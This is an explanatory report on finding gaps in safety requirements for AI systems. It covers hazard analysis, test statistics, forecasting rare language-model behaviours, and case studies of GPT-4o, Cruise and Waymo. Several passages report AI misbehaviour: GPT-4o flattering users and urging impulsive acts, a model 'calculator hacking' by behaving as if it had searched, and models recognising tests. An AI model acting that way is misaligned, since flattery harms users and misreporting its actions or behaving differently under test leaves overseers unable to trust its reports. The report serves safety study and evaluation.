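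The handbook describes its four categories as "provably complete". Any unsafe action must fit one of them, but a team can still miss circumstances in which an action is unsafe. "The software sends no alert when one is needed" covers the new virus, the late blood results and a flat phone battery, but the team has to think of each of these itself, so it needs a good description of the ward.

### Describing the ward in enough detail

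In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2026), Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York explain how to write such a description. The guidance covers systems that can make decisions without direct human control, including those that share responsibility with people.

The developer first defines what the system does by itself and then describes its operating conditions in an "operational domain model". This description limits the scenarios in which the developer must show that the system is safe. Some scenarios within those limits will still be unidentified, and the developer tries to leave as few of them as possible. Hawkins and colleagues accept that an exhaustive list is impossible in a complex, open environment. They also require a separate argument that the system remains safe when it leaves its intended conditions.

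The right level of detail is hard to judge. A model for an office robot that includes doors but not their material would not show that some sensors cannot detect a translucent door. A model for a shuttle bus should distinguish children from adults. For the sepsis alert, "blood results, with the time of each" is better than "blood results", which is too coarse. But ten features of a ward with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, more than any team could discuss.

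The developer then examines each decision the system makes, using a table that lists the actual situation, the situation as the system represents it, the actions it could take, and their consequences. The table separates failures to detect a situation from failures to respond to it correctly, which are easy to confuse. Better sensors would help if an insulin pump failed to detect a rise in a patient's blood sugar, but not if it detected the rise and still left the dose unchanged.

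Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking the resulting list of hazardous scenarios with an independent review or a simulation, and comparing the operating scenarios with data from systems already in use. The hospital could ask the vendor for incident reports from other customers, which would cost very little.

### Failures between people and software

The York guidance looks mainly at the system's decisions. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method for the points where people and software exchange information, and they want developers to use it during design. It has five steps:

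1. Draw the activities of the people and the software side by side.
2. Mark each point where information passes between them.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each point.
4. Reword these failures for the particular system.
5. Trace the causes and effects of each failure through the diagram.

Two sets of questions help with the third step. One covers whether people will use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or stop using it. The other covers the software's behavior, including how often its output is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, and whether a small change in the input can greatly change the output.

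The worked example is an imaginary system that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. It draws on a real incident in December 2023, in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. After a few recommendations that they cannot understand in time, a controller may ignore all the advice or follow it without understanding it. The same software fault can thus cause opposite human errors, which a developer would miss by testing only the software.

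Nurses on the ward may stop hurrying to respond if they get many false alarms. If they trust the software, they may also assume that patients are fine whenever their phones are silent. An analyst using the method should find the first problem fairly easily, because an alert is an exchange of information and appears in the diagram as an arrow. The second is harder to find because the diagram has no arrow for silence, so the analyst would have to ask what people conclude when the software sends nothing. It would be sensible to add that question to the list.

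Larwood and colleagues do not claim that their questions are exhaustive, and their example is imaginary, so it cannot show how many real failures the method would catch. There is also little evidence for comparable guidance. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, said that its assurance objectives for autonomous systems were based more on theory than on practice, although several projects had already applied them.

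### How well people and tools anticipate harm

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people name a wider range of harms when they get help. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, they asked 45 participants to describe the possible benefits and harms of health applications such as stress monitors. One group worked without help. Before starting, the second group read short stories, written by a language model, in which such a system helped or harmed someone, and the third discussed stories with simulated experts.

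The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types of harm. In the group without help, 79% of the answers fell into three types: worse health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. Some types, such as cultural harms, came up only in the discussion group. To measure the spread, Zhao and colleagues used Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that belong to type *i*. The entropy *H* is zero if everyone names the same type and rises as the answers spread out. Raising 2 to the power of *H* gives the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy.

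| Group | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common types |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 2.33 | 5.0 |
| Stories only | 2.93 | 7.6 |
| Stories and discussion | 3.70 | 13.0 |

These differences are large and statistically significant. But the stories described harms, so some participants may have repeated what they had read. The two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately. Most participants had technical backgrounds, and none of the applications was a hospital system. Most importantly, the study measured the variety of harms people named. A nurse who named only one harm, that colleagues would take fewer readings, would have scored zero, even though that answer would have been more useful to the hospital than ten unlikely ones.

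Other tools show people what has gone wrong elsewhere. Farsight (2024) found incident reports that resembled a developer's instructions to a language model and let the developer edit a generated list of uses, people affected and harms. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), a successor, compares a new product with 2,034 recorded incidents on eight features, such as the field of use and the intended users, and on the wording of their descriptions. It then shows the incidents that seem most relevant, with scenarios for how something similar might happen.

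Tang and colleagues asked 21 people familiar with AI to assess a product with the tool. The participants appeared to consider a broader range of risks and relied more on past incidents to justify their judgements. They also named things the comparison lacked, which the researchers turned into 13 further features, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. These additions may be the most useful result, because two hospitals could buy the same sepsis software and match on all eight original features even though only one had kept its old screening round.

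The original version beat a generic method in 86% of comparisons and the extended version beat it in 91%, but the extended version was judged by revised criteria, so the two figures do not measure an improvement. A language model judged these comparisons, though the researchers checked a sample against human opinion, and a language model had also supplied the ratings used to train the tool. Incident collections can miss consequences too, since people tend to report a crash or a scandal, not a slow decline in how often nurses take a pulse.

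Neither study followed a product into use to see which harms occurred. A better test would give teams a system's pre-launch documents and compare the harms they predict with those recorded after launch. A test of prediction tools based on language models would need a new system, because a model's training data may include accounts of an older system's failures.

### When to stop searching

A search could go on forever, and the standards only partly help a team decide when to stop. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios exist. Without that total, a team cannot work out what share of them it has found.

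Under the standard, the team instead decides beforehand how much risk is acceptable and then tests whether the system stays below that level. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the standard's example of an emergency brake, which must not cause unintended braking more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The average distance between such collisions is the total distance driven in a year divided by the number of collisions, and the team can make the limit stricter by adding a safety factor. Similarly, the hospital could require that no more patients with sepsis go unnoticed than under the old screening round, if it knows how many went unnoticed then.

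This rule helps because a test in real conditions also exposes the system to hazards that nobody has listed. Such tests can be very expensive, but Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the amount of test driving and found that none could fully replace it. Their finding is more credible because Continental, the car-parts company that funded the work, would presumably have preferred the opposite answer.

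If two groups search separately, the hospital can roughly estimate how many hazards both missed, counting only those that people can find by thinking. Suppose the first group finds 30 hazards and the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first group has found 75% of the second group's hazards. If it found 75% of all such hazards, there are about 40 in total. Together the groups have found 36, so about four are missing. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of animal populations.

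The estimate is likely to be too low, because both groups will find the obvious hazards and may miss some of the same less obvious ones. If neither group includes anyone from the laboratory, the weekend delays will not affect the estimate. The estimate also leaves out hazards that nobody could have thought of. But if the two lists hardly overlap, the hospital should certainly keep looking.

The team working on the sepsis alert could sensibly stop searching when a new method or a new group of people adds no serious hazard to the list. Before stopping, it should have asked night nurses, weekend technicians and someone from another hospital that uses the software. It should then record which methods it used, whom it asked, which concerns it dismissed and why.

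### Judging foresight after the harm

That record becomes important if a patient dies. An investigator will ask whether the hospital or the vendor could have foreseen the cause. The investigator will already know what happened, which the team had to guess beforehand. People tend to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, which is called hindsight bias.

Suppose the team had written down 200 concerns, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of coming true in the first year. On average, two would come true. Afterwards those two would look like clear warnings that somebody ignored, although nothing had distinguished them from the other 198. An investigator who reads only the concerns that came true will judge the team more harshly than one who reads the whole list.

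Organisations also have a reason to call a harm unforeseeable when it was not. Koopman and Widen write that after a robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian, the company tried to portray the event as an unforeseeable freak accident. They found it highly problematic for a vehicle to move off without first locating a person it had just struck. The exact sequence of events may well have been hard to predict, but it is not far-fetched that a person might be lying near a stopped car.

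An investigator can judge more fairly by looking at the search instead of the outcome, and asking whether a competent team using ordinary methods would have found the problem. A single conversation with the laboratory would have revealed the weekend delays, so the hospital could hardly call them unforeseeable. The quiet phone is a closer case, since a team would have found it only by analysing the nurses' actions as well as the software's. A reviewer who has not heard about the death could also rank the original concerns by how urgent they seemed on the evidence available at the time.

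All this depends on an honest record, which a cautious lawyer might advise against keeping. Written concerns show that the team foresaw the harm, so a shorter list makes it easier to claim ignorance. Article 9 of the EU AI Act partly removes this option for high-risk systems by requiring providers to document their risk management. An investigator can also compare a suspiciously short list with public prompts and incident collections, and ask why it omits items that others had already published.

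## Calculating what tests before use can show

Once the team has stopped searching, the hospital tries the sepsis alerts on 1,000 patients. Doctors then review every record and find nobody whom the alerts harmed, for instance by reassuring a nurse while a patient was getting worse. The alerts could still harm up to about 150 of the 50,000 inpatients the hospital treats each year.

### The rule of three

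Let *p* be the true share of patients whom the alerts harm. A single patient escapes harm with probability 1 − *p*. If the patients are independent of one another, all *n* patients in a trial escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean trial becomes less likely as *p* rises, so the hospital can rule out any value of *p* that would make its clean trial too unlikely. By convention, that means a probability below 5%. The largest value it cannot rule out is the solution of:

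(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 2.996/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If no failures occur in a test on *n* patients, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 patients the bound is 0.3%, or 150 failures among 50,000 patients.

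| Patients in a trial without harm | Upper bound on the rate | Patients harmed per 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 |

The last trial would include every patient the hospital treats for three years. The hospital can also use the rule to plan a trial. If it will accept at most one harmed patient in 1,000, it needs a trial of about 3,000 patients in which no one is harmed.

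The figure of 150 is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. But even if the alerts were going to harm 50 patients a year, or one in 1,000, a trial of 1,000 patients would find no harm 37% of the time. If the doctors had found one harmed patient, the same reasoning would give an upper limit of about 4.7/*n*, or 237 patients a year.

Drug safety specialists use the rule when a suspected side effect has not appeared in any trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If 60 of the hospital's 1,000 patients were on dialysis, the bound for dialysis patients would be 3/60, or 5%, which is too high to be reassuring. The rule may also give a side effect that nobody saw in the trials a higher official frequency than it really has.

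### Road deaths and flight software

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same equation to self-driving cars. They write *R* for the probability of driving one mile without a failure and *C* for the level of confidence:

*C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ, and therefore *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln *R*

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly three trillion miles of driving, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With 95% confidence, the number of miles is:

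*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to complete the test, which allows no deaths. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would cause three deaths over that distance on average, so it would pass only 5% of the time. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about one time in four.

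If some deaths occur, the developer can estimate the rate instead. With *x* deaths, the relative uncertainty is about 1.96/√*x*, so a precision of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock think a few million miles could be enough for those.

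A fleet of 5,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about three months. But a fleet of that size would probably already be carrying passengers, so the test would no longer take place before use.

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter requirements. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. If its failure rate is constant, the average time to failure is 10/(−ln(1 − 10⁻⁹)), which is about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

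Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which six successive repairs reduced a program's probability of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. If this trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Developers could also have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to find the same things difficult. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The developers would therefore have to measure directly how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing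 the whole system.

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept less strict requirements or stop trying to prove such reliability by experiment, and wrote that "neither option is very appealing." They found one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly and that a computer can test quickly. If a program gets one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing would take 1.3 years. The sepsis software is fairly close to this exception, because the vendor could replay a year of patient records in much less than a year. A replay would show which alerts the software would have sent, but not how the nurses would have responded.

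Tests are much more useful for common failures, and the hospital does not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Even so, its requirement that the software catch at least 80% of sepsis cases is hard to check on one ward. A thousand patients on the surgical ward include about 20 with sepsis. If the software catches 16 of them, the true share of cases it catches could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. The team would need several years of surgical records, or else accept a much less certain answer for that ward than for the whole hospital.

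### When the assumptions fail

The figure of 150 is valid only if patients' outcomes are independent of each other, the trial takes place under the same conditions as later use, and the doctors recognise every harm, none of which is quite true in a hospital.

Suppose the 1,000 patients came through in 50 shifts of 20, and the alerts fail mainly when the phone network goes down. Everybody on a shift is then at risk together, so the hospital has really run 50 trials. The bound becomes 3/50, or 6%. Most cases are less extreme, and statisticians often approximate them with an effective number of trials:

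*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of patients per shift and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes, which is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if patients on the same shift always have the same outcome. With 20 patients per shift and a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand patients give about as much information as 345 independent patients.

Doctors may also overlook harm, especially when a patient was already very ill. If they recognise only a share *d* of the harm, the trial bounds *dp* instead of *p*, and the bound on *p* rises to 3/(*dn*). When researchers report that a treatment had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly they looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

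| What went wrong in the trial | Upper bound on the rate | Patients harmed per 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% | 150 |
| Doctors recognised half of the harm | 0.6% | 300 |
| Patients on the same shift had a correlation of 0.1 | 0.87% | 435 |
| Whole shifts failed together | 6% | 3,000 |
| The trial took place only on weekdays | No bound for weekend patients | Unknown |

The last row is the most serious. If risks at weekends differ from those on weekdays, a larger weekday trial does not reduce the uncertainty about weekends, when blood results are late. Likewise, if risks change over time, a larger trial in one period does not reduce the uncertainty about later periods. During the first weeks of a trial, nurses probably still take readings as often as before, and the trial ends before a silent phone can lead them to take fewer. Butler and Finelli point out that a failure rate that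 changes over time requires even more testing, because the tester has to estimate it separately for each period. A software update raises the same difficulty, because the trial was of the old version.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

The gap between testing and use is greater for large language models, which may answer billions of queries a day, while a typical safety test contains hundreds or thousands. If all 1,000 answers in a test are harmless, the rule of three still allows for up to three million harmful answers per billion.

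In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query. A language model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that received a harmless answer may produce a harmful one on the ten-thousandth attempt. The researchers call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries where this probability is highest, so they study how the highest value grows as the number of queries increases.

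They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, which stretches out the very small values:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. For many kinds of data, the top of the distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. The logarithm of *S*(*ψ*), the share of queries that score above *ψ*, then falls along a straight line:

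ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they look for the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. Setting *S*(*ψ*) to 1/*n* gives −ln *n* = *aψ* + *b*, and therefore:

*ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

The last step converts this score back into a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)). Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this table. Every tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the score, which gives the other rows.

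| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Chance that it produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

Jones and colleagues tried this mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, with queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. A factor of ten is a wide margin, because a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment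 with sampled answers, the forecasts were correct in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, so it cannot cover a change in the kind of queries, such as when people adapt their queries after each refusal. The largest deployment in the experiments was a thousand times the size of the test. Going from a thousand queries to a billion would mean trusting the straight line far beyond that range. Someone must also have defined the behaviour beforehand, so the method can help with items already on a requirement list but cannot find missing ones.

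Estimating the small probabilities takes a great many answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number by altering a model so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighting each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, but it requires access to the model's internal workings. The results also depended heavily on wording. One model had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when the researchers reworded the question. A developer who tests only one wording of each question could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred thousand.

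The source of the queries also matters. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events, such as extremely long answers, by multiplying the probabilities of a series of more common steps. If the chance of reaching each level of severity from the one before is one in ten, the estimated chance of reaching the sixth level is one in a million. But they generate their prompts mathematically, and warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

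### Comparing predictions with what happened

Few developers have published predictions about a model's behaviour and then checked them after release. OpenAI's researchers did so in Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after release the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

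When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For types of forbidden content, where the researchers could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

The simulation did less well against the simple prediction that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that prediction in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

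They traced most of the large errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Like the weekday trial, this suggests that mismatched conditions can cause larger errors than a small sample. The result is also encouraging, because engineers can often fix a test environment. Some 2026 models also show signs of recognising tests, which makes tests a less reliable guide to their behaviour in use, although Williams and colleagues found such signs much less often when the test consisted of real conversations.

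Even a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. The simulation also reuses the users' original messages, so it cannot show how people would change their behaviour in response to a new model. Replaying old patient records through the sepsis software has the same limitation, because the nurses who took those readings were working without the alerts.

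OpenAI says it has used such simulations in decisions about releases. Outsiders can do something similar with public data, but less accurately. Predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

All these calculations concern a failure that somebody has already named. In 1953, I. J. Good published a formula, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how often something new will turn up. If people have recorded *n* incidents, and *s* kinds have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about *s*/*n*.

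To see why, let *p*ᵢ be the share of all incidents that belong to kind *i*. This kind appears exactly once among *n* incidents with probability *np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of kinds seen once, and dividing by *n* gives:

expected *s*/*n* = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The next incident is of a new kind if it belongs to some kind *i* that is missing from all *n* earlier incidents. The probability of this is:

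chance of a new kind = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − *p*ᵢ in each term. This factor is very close to 1 for rare kinds, which make up most of the unseen ones, so the estimate is only slightly too high on average.

Suppose nobody came to harm in the hospital's trial, but staff reported 120 incidents:

| Kind of incident | Reports |
|---|---|
| Blood results arrived late | 48 |
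| An alert came while the nurse was treating an emergency | 30 |
| A phone battery was flat | 20 |
| An alert went to a nurse who had gone off duty | 10 |
| Somebody entered readings for the wrong patient | 6 |
| Six other kinds, reported once each | 6 |

The chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 6/120, or 5%. If incidents continue at the same rate, 50,000 patients will produce about 6,000 incidents a year. About 300 of these will be of kinds that did not occur in the trial, and they could include anywhere from one new kind to 300.

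*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes using this estimate to decide when software is ready for release. The upper bound holds only on average. In the paper's simulation of 50 user reports on a program with 20 equally common defects, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true value 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of the runs. A hospital that wanted a safe limit would have to add a margin.

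*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies similar reasoning to operating conditions. It estimates how much of a system's use will occur in conditions for which the developers have too little data. The hospital could count combinations of ward, time of day and patient group in the same way to find out how much of its normal work the trial left out.

The estimate depends on how people sort the incidents. If the hospital grouped the six kinds that were each reported once into a single kind called "other problems", no kind would have occurred only once, and the estimate would fall from 5% to zero. The estimate also doesn't show whether a new kind of incident would be trivial or fatal.

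Above all, the hospital needs a record of incidents from a trial or real use that includes every repetition. The vendor's list of known bugs is unsuitable because it probably has one entry for each bug, so every kind would appear to have occurred once and the formula would give 100%. The estimate also leaves out problems that nobody reports. For example, a nurse is unlikely to report that a reading was never taken.

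## Four systems in use and what their requirements missed

The hospital will need months to collect its own incidents, but it can learn from organisations that found gaps in their requirements after putting AI systems into use. In the cases below, a language model flattered its users, a robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian, a fleet of robotaxis blocked streets during a power cut, and a sepsis alert did much worse in a new hospital than its developer's figures suggested.

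At first sight, each case shows a different way a requirement list can fail. The list may have no item for a principle. Following an item may do harm in a situation that nobody listed. A system may pass every item separately but fail when several things happen together. A threshold that a system meets in one place may not carry over to another.

### GPT-4o and the missing test for flattery

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidance for its models, discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports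 that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI had run automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding, and experienced staff had spent time talking to the model. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, but also covered questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, a small number of ChatGPT users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings and how they used it. The results were generally good, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but OpenAI had not yet made their work part of that process.

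OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together made the model sycophantic, though each had looked beneficial by itself. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The same preference made the trial with users a poor check. The model was flattering the people who judged it, so a worse model could get a better score. The hospital would make a similar mistake if it judged its alerts by asking nurses whether they felt reassured when none came.

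People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The expert testers did not name it as a problem, but some said that the new model "felt" slightly off. The company weighed these impressions against the good results and released the update because the users in the trial liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

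OpenAI then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is indirect measurements or testers' impressions.

A better list would almost certainly have caught the flattery. The principle was in writing and the staff knew about the risk, so a reviewer who checked which test covered each rule in the Model Spec would have found the gap quickly. The list would also have needed a threshold, because a model that never agrees with anyone is not much use. A test for flattery is less certain to have caught the encouragement of anger and impulsive acts. OpenAI wrote that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. To include it, whoever wrote the list would have had to notice that the operating conditions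 had changed.

### Cruise and the pullover after a collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless robotaxis in San Francisco. After a collision, the software either pulled the car over out of traffic or stopped it and kept it in place, depending on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed (Cruise, *Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman warns in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that, despite the name, such a stop is not necessarily the least risky option.

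On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk, throwing her into the path of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct what happened and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company had dealt with regulators afterwards. Cruise (2024) published both reports together, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

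| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 miles per hour |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, and the last chance to avoid her by braking passes |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 miles per hour and then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with her underneath |
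| 5.8 | A difference in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The software had classified the impact as a side collision. If it had recognised a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light, could detect only the woman's raised leg because the car blocked the rest of her body. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover was supposed to end, but a mislabelled lane edge on its map led the software to reject the spot. The car could have continued for up to 100 feet.

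Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed, so this was the kind of danger that ISO 21448 covers. Before the crash, one California agency had allowed Cruise to operate without safety drivers, and another had allowed it to charge for rides. Cruise had also driven more than five million miles and, by its own count, had injured no pedestrians. The published version of Exponent's report blacks out Cruise's justification for the areas where a car could pull over, so outsiders cannot judge how well the company had examined that part of the design.

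More driving might not have helped. After the crash, Cruise estimated that this behaviour could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is 39% at the higher rate (1 − e^(−0.5)) and 5% at the lower.

Some Cruise employees thought it unrealistic to expect the car to keep track of a pedestrian in such a crash, and the phrase "insane hypothetical" came up in their discussions. The chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". But the list could have covered it without predicting the Nissan, by including the rule Koopman proposes, that a car should not move after a collision until its software has located every pedestrian, including anyone underneath. Exponent, which Cruise was paying, concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have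 driven on without investigating.

The question "when would it be dangerous to pull over?" leads fairly directly to this requirement. Detecting a person under a car is difficult, but a simpler rule would have been enough. In a second article, Koopman (2024) says the car could have avoided the dragging by waiting for remote confirmation before it moved. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers wanted cars to clear the road quickly because the public had criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic. This guess plausibly explains how a sensible requirement to keep traffic moving could have made a dangerous manoeuvre look safe.

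Cruise recalled 950 copies of the software and wrote an update that would have kept the car still in this crash. After the recall, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. The company did itself more damage by the way it reported the crash to regulators. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials the next day, but in most of those meetings nobody mentioned it. Cruise's staff played a video and waited for questions, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence of intent to mislead regulators, but it interviewed only people from the company's side.

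### Waymo and the queue for remote help

Koopman proposed fixing the problem by having the car wait for a person. Waymo, another robotaxi company, already had its cars do this at some traffic lights, and in December 2025 this waiting caused problems of its own.

When a traffic light has no power, Waymo's software treats the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. On 20 December, a power cut affected almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post from the following week, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests came in a burst, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for answers.

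Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with a state regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests began to rise well above their usual number at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended without anyone having to fetch the car. Waymo adds that some of these stops were due to ordinary traffic jams rather than dark signals.

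When such a burst doubles the number of requests, the wait can grow from seconds to minutes. Suppose ten remote workers each need half a minute per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 15 requests a minute arrive at a steady pace, cars hardly wait. If 30 a minute arrive, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will get its answer ten minutes later. Tests of a single car would not reveal this delay, even if the car crossed many dark junctions.

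The city's account is less favourable. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another incident held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

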